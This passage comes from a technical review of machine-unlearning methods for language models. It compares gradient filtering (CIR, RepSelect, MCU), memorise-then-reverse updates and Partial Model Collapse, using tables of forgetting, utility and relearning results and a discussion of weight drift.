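One rule is to make large updates where the retain loss is flat and small ones where it is steep. Sondej and colleagues arrive at a version of this rule for weight matrices, and now recommend taking the directions from retain-set gradients and dividing by the squared singular values. For facts about real people in Qwen3.5-9B, the probability of the answers after relearning was 23.8% with this method, compared with 37.5% when the directions came from the forget set.

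The RepSelect paper doesn't report the method's total L2 drift, only the share of each update that lies in the 50 strongest directions, out of several hundred analysed. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the share was about 6% for RepSelect and 33% to 41% for the other methods. These shares depend only on an update's direction, so doubling its length would not change them.

### Changing the loss instead of the gradient

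Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the hidden representations before calculating the forget loss, whereas CIR filters them out of the gradient. Besides the test of MLP Breaking on computer security described earlier, they tried RMU and two more forget sets, hazardous biology and the dates of twentieth-century events. The two filters affected utility differently. The table gives MMLU scores for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 65.1% before unlearning.

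| Forget set | Forget loss | No filter | MCU | CIR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer security | RMU | 52.8 | 49.3 | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| | MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| biology | RMU | 45.5 | 46.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 |
| | MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 60.3 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| dates | RMU | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| | MLP Breaking | 60.8 | 61.5 | 64.6 | 63.8 |

CIR raised MMLU scores in all six cases, by up to 18 points. MCU alone lowered them in three cases and raised them slightly in the other three. But MCU made forgetting more durable, lowering accuracy after relearning in all twelve comparisons, with or without CIR, although sometimes by less than a point.

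The difference makes sense if the damage comes from the gradient. Removing a direction from the loss doesn't remove it from the weight update, because the error signal still passes back through the rest of the network. Filtering the gradient controls the update more directly.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether it matters which directions MCU removes. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, they removed either the dominant components, an equal number of middling components, or an equal number of random directions. Accuracy on computer security after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the dominant components, 36.9% with the middling components, 37.6% with random directions, and 37.2% when they removed nothing. Removing random directions therefore had no benefit. MMLU was about the same in all these models, so the control supports the claim about relearning but provides no evidence about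 utility. The main results don't include weight drift.

### Memorise first, then reverse

Another group of experiments changes where the update comes from. In *Memorize to Forget*, as the second half of its title calls the approach, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent altogether. They train the original model to memorise the forget set even better, while a KL loss keeps its predictions on the retain set unchanged. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

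$$\theta_u = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{mem}}).$$

For a single small step, reversing the memorisation is the same as gradient ascent, because reversing a step of descent gives a step of ascent. Over many steps, the two differ. Suppose word A in the two-word network starts with a lead of 1, and each step changes the lead by $1 - p_A$. Ten steps of ascent lower the lead by 6.6, and a hundred lower it by about 97. Ten steps of memorisation raise it by 1.5, and a hundred by only about 3.6, because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. Reversing the memorisation therefore produces a limited change, which the developer can scale by choosing $\alpha$.

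This also tests the effect of distance in unlearning itself. For a given memorising model, the L2 drift is exactly $\alpha\,\|\theta_{\text{mem}} - \theta_0\|$ and the direction never changes. Huang and colleagues don't give the absolute distance, so the table sets it to 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The model is Llama-2-7B, and the knowledge scores come from the MUSE news articles.

| $\alpha$ | Drift | Forget-set knowledge | Retain-set knowledge | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility |
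|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 38.6 | 56.2 | 0.015 | 0.631 |
| 1 | 2 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 0.018 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 4 | 19.8 | 55.2 | 0.026 | 0.641 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 54.9 | 0.063 | 0.650 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 0.032 | 0.642 |
| retrained | – | 33.1 | 55.0 | 1.000 | 0.627 |

On the news articles, increasing the distance eightfold lowered retain-set knowledge by only 1.3 points. Doubling the distance again lowered it by 5.4 points and brought almost no further forgetting. Damage along this direction therefore stayed small over a long distance before it rose. On TOFU, utility didn't fall below the original's at any of the larger distances.

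With $\alpha = 1$, the model's knowledge of the articles is closest to the retrained model's, while $\alpha = 4$ removes too much. However, $\alpha = 4$ does better on MUSE's test for traces of the training data.

At every $\alpha$, the new method forgot more and preserved more than gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, which scored 50.2 on the forget set and 44.8 on the retain set. The main comparison, with plain gradient ascent and NPO, is less fair because neither had a retain loss, and both scored zero on the retain set. On TOFU, even gradient ascent left utility at 0.633, so the new method had no collapse to prevent.

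Huang and colleagues found that memorisation moved the weights in almost exactly the opposite direction to NPO, so the reversed update points in nearly the same direction as NPO's. Better control of the distance could explain the improvement, but so could a small difference in direction, because a minor component along a steep direction can cause most of the damage. We can't tell which explanation is right without NPO's drift on the same runs.

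### Training on the model's own answers

Scholten and colleagues also avoid ascent, but they never train on the forget-set answers at all. Partial Model Collapse samples several answers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to a forget-set question from the current model and gives each a reward $r$, which is higher the fewer words it shares with the original model's answer. It picks one with probability

$$\Pr(x_i) = \frac{e^{r(x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r(x_j)/\tau}}$$

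and trains the model on it, together with ordinary training on the retain set. A small $\tau$ makes it choose the highest-scoring answer almost every time.

Suppose the model gives its old answer 90% of the time, it samples five answers, and training always picks a different answer if one appears. At least one of the five is different with probability $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$. If the next model learns these proportions perfectly, it gives the old answer 59% of the time, and the model after that gives it 7% of the time. No step directly pushes a probability towards zero. The process can't start if the model never produces an alternative, but Scholten and colleagues did not see this happen in practice.

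Scholten and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU's fictional authors from three models with up to 12 billion weights, and tried 100 settings for every method. Partial Model Collapse gave a better trade-off between utility and forgetting than the six alternatives, which included gradient difference and NPO. It also had little effect on MMLU scores. Answers to the forget-set questions became refusals, inventions or gibberish. The study did not test relearning.

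A test on Wikipedia text shows the effect of using a different source of training data. For words that also occur in the forget set, the test compared each unlearned model's probabilities with those from a model trained only on the retain set. NPO lowered the probability by 0.12 on average, and some words went from near certainty to zero. With Partial Model Collapse, the changes were small and centred on zero. This fits the earlier finding that suppressing common words causes part of the damage.

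Scholten and colleagues don't report weight drift in their main results, but one observation suggests the model did not stay close to its starting point. Utility fell considerably when the answers collapsed, then quickly recovered. They suspect the final model may not be linearly connected to the original, which would mean that a loss barrier lies between them. If so, retain-set training repaired the model at a new point in weight space instead of keeping it near the original.

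### Less movement or different movement

Shorter updates preserve utility when the direction stays the same. Averaging CLIP's weights showed this for fine-tuning, and the last doubling of $\alpha$ showed it for unlearning. The L2-SP results also support this, though part of the benefit came from learning less. But a shorter update isn't needed to explain any of the gains from filtering. RepSelect improved forgetting at equal KL divergence, and CIR raised MMLU while forget-set accuracy before relearning stayed within eight points of the unfiltered version. In the linear example, an update that preserves more utility with similar forgetting has to be longer.

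Experiments that change the source of the update are less conclusive. Reversed memorisation seems to move the weights in the same direction as NPO, with better control over how far they move, while Partial Model Collapse changes the loss, the training text and probably where the weights end up, all in the same experiment.

Filtered updates therefore probably do less damage because they move the weights in a different direction, even though they may move them further. Nobody has confirmed that they move the weights further, because the studies of CIR, RepSelect and MCU don't give the total drift. A direct test would compare the plain and filtered updates twice, once at equal length and once at equal forgetting. This would take little compute with RepSelect, which stores the finished update and can apply it at any strength without further training.
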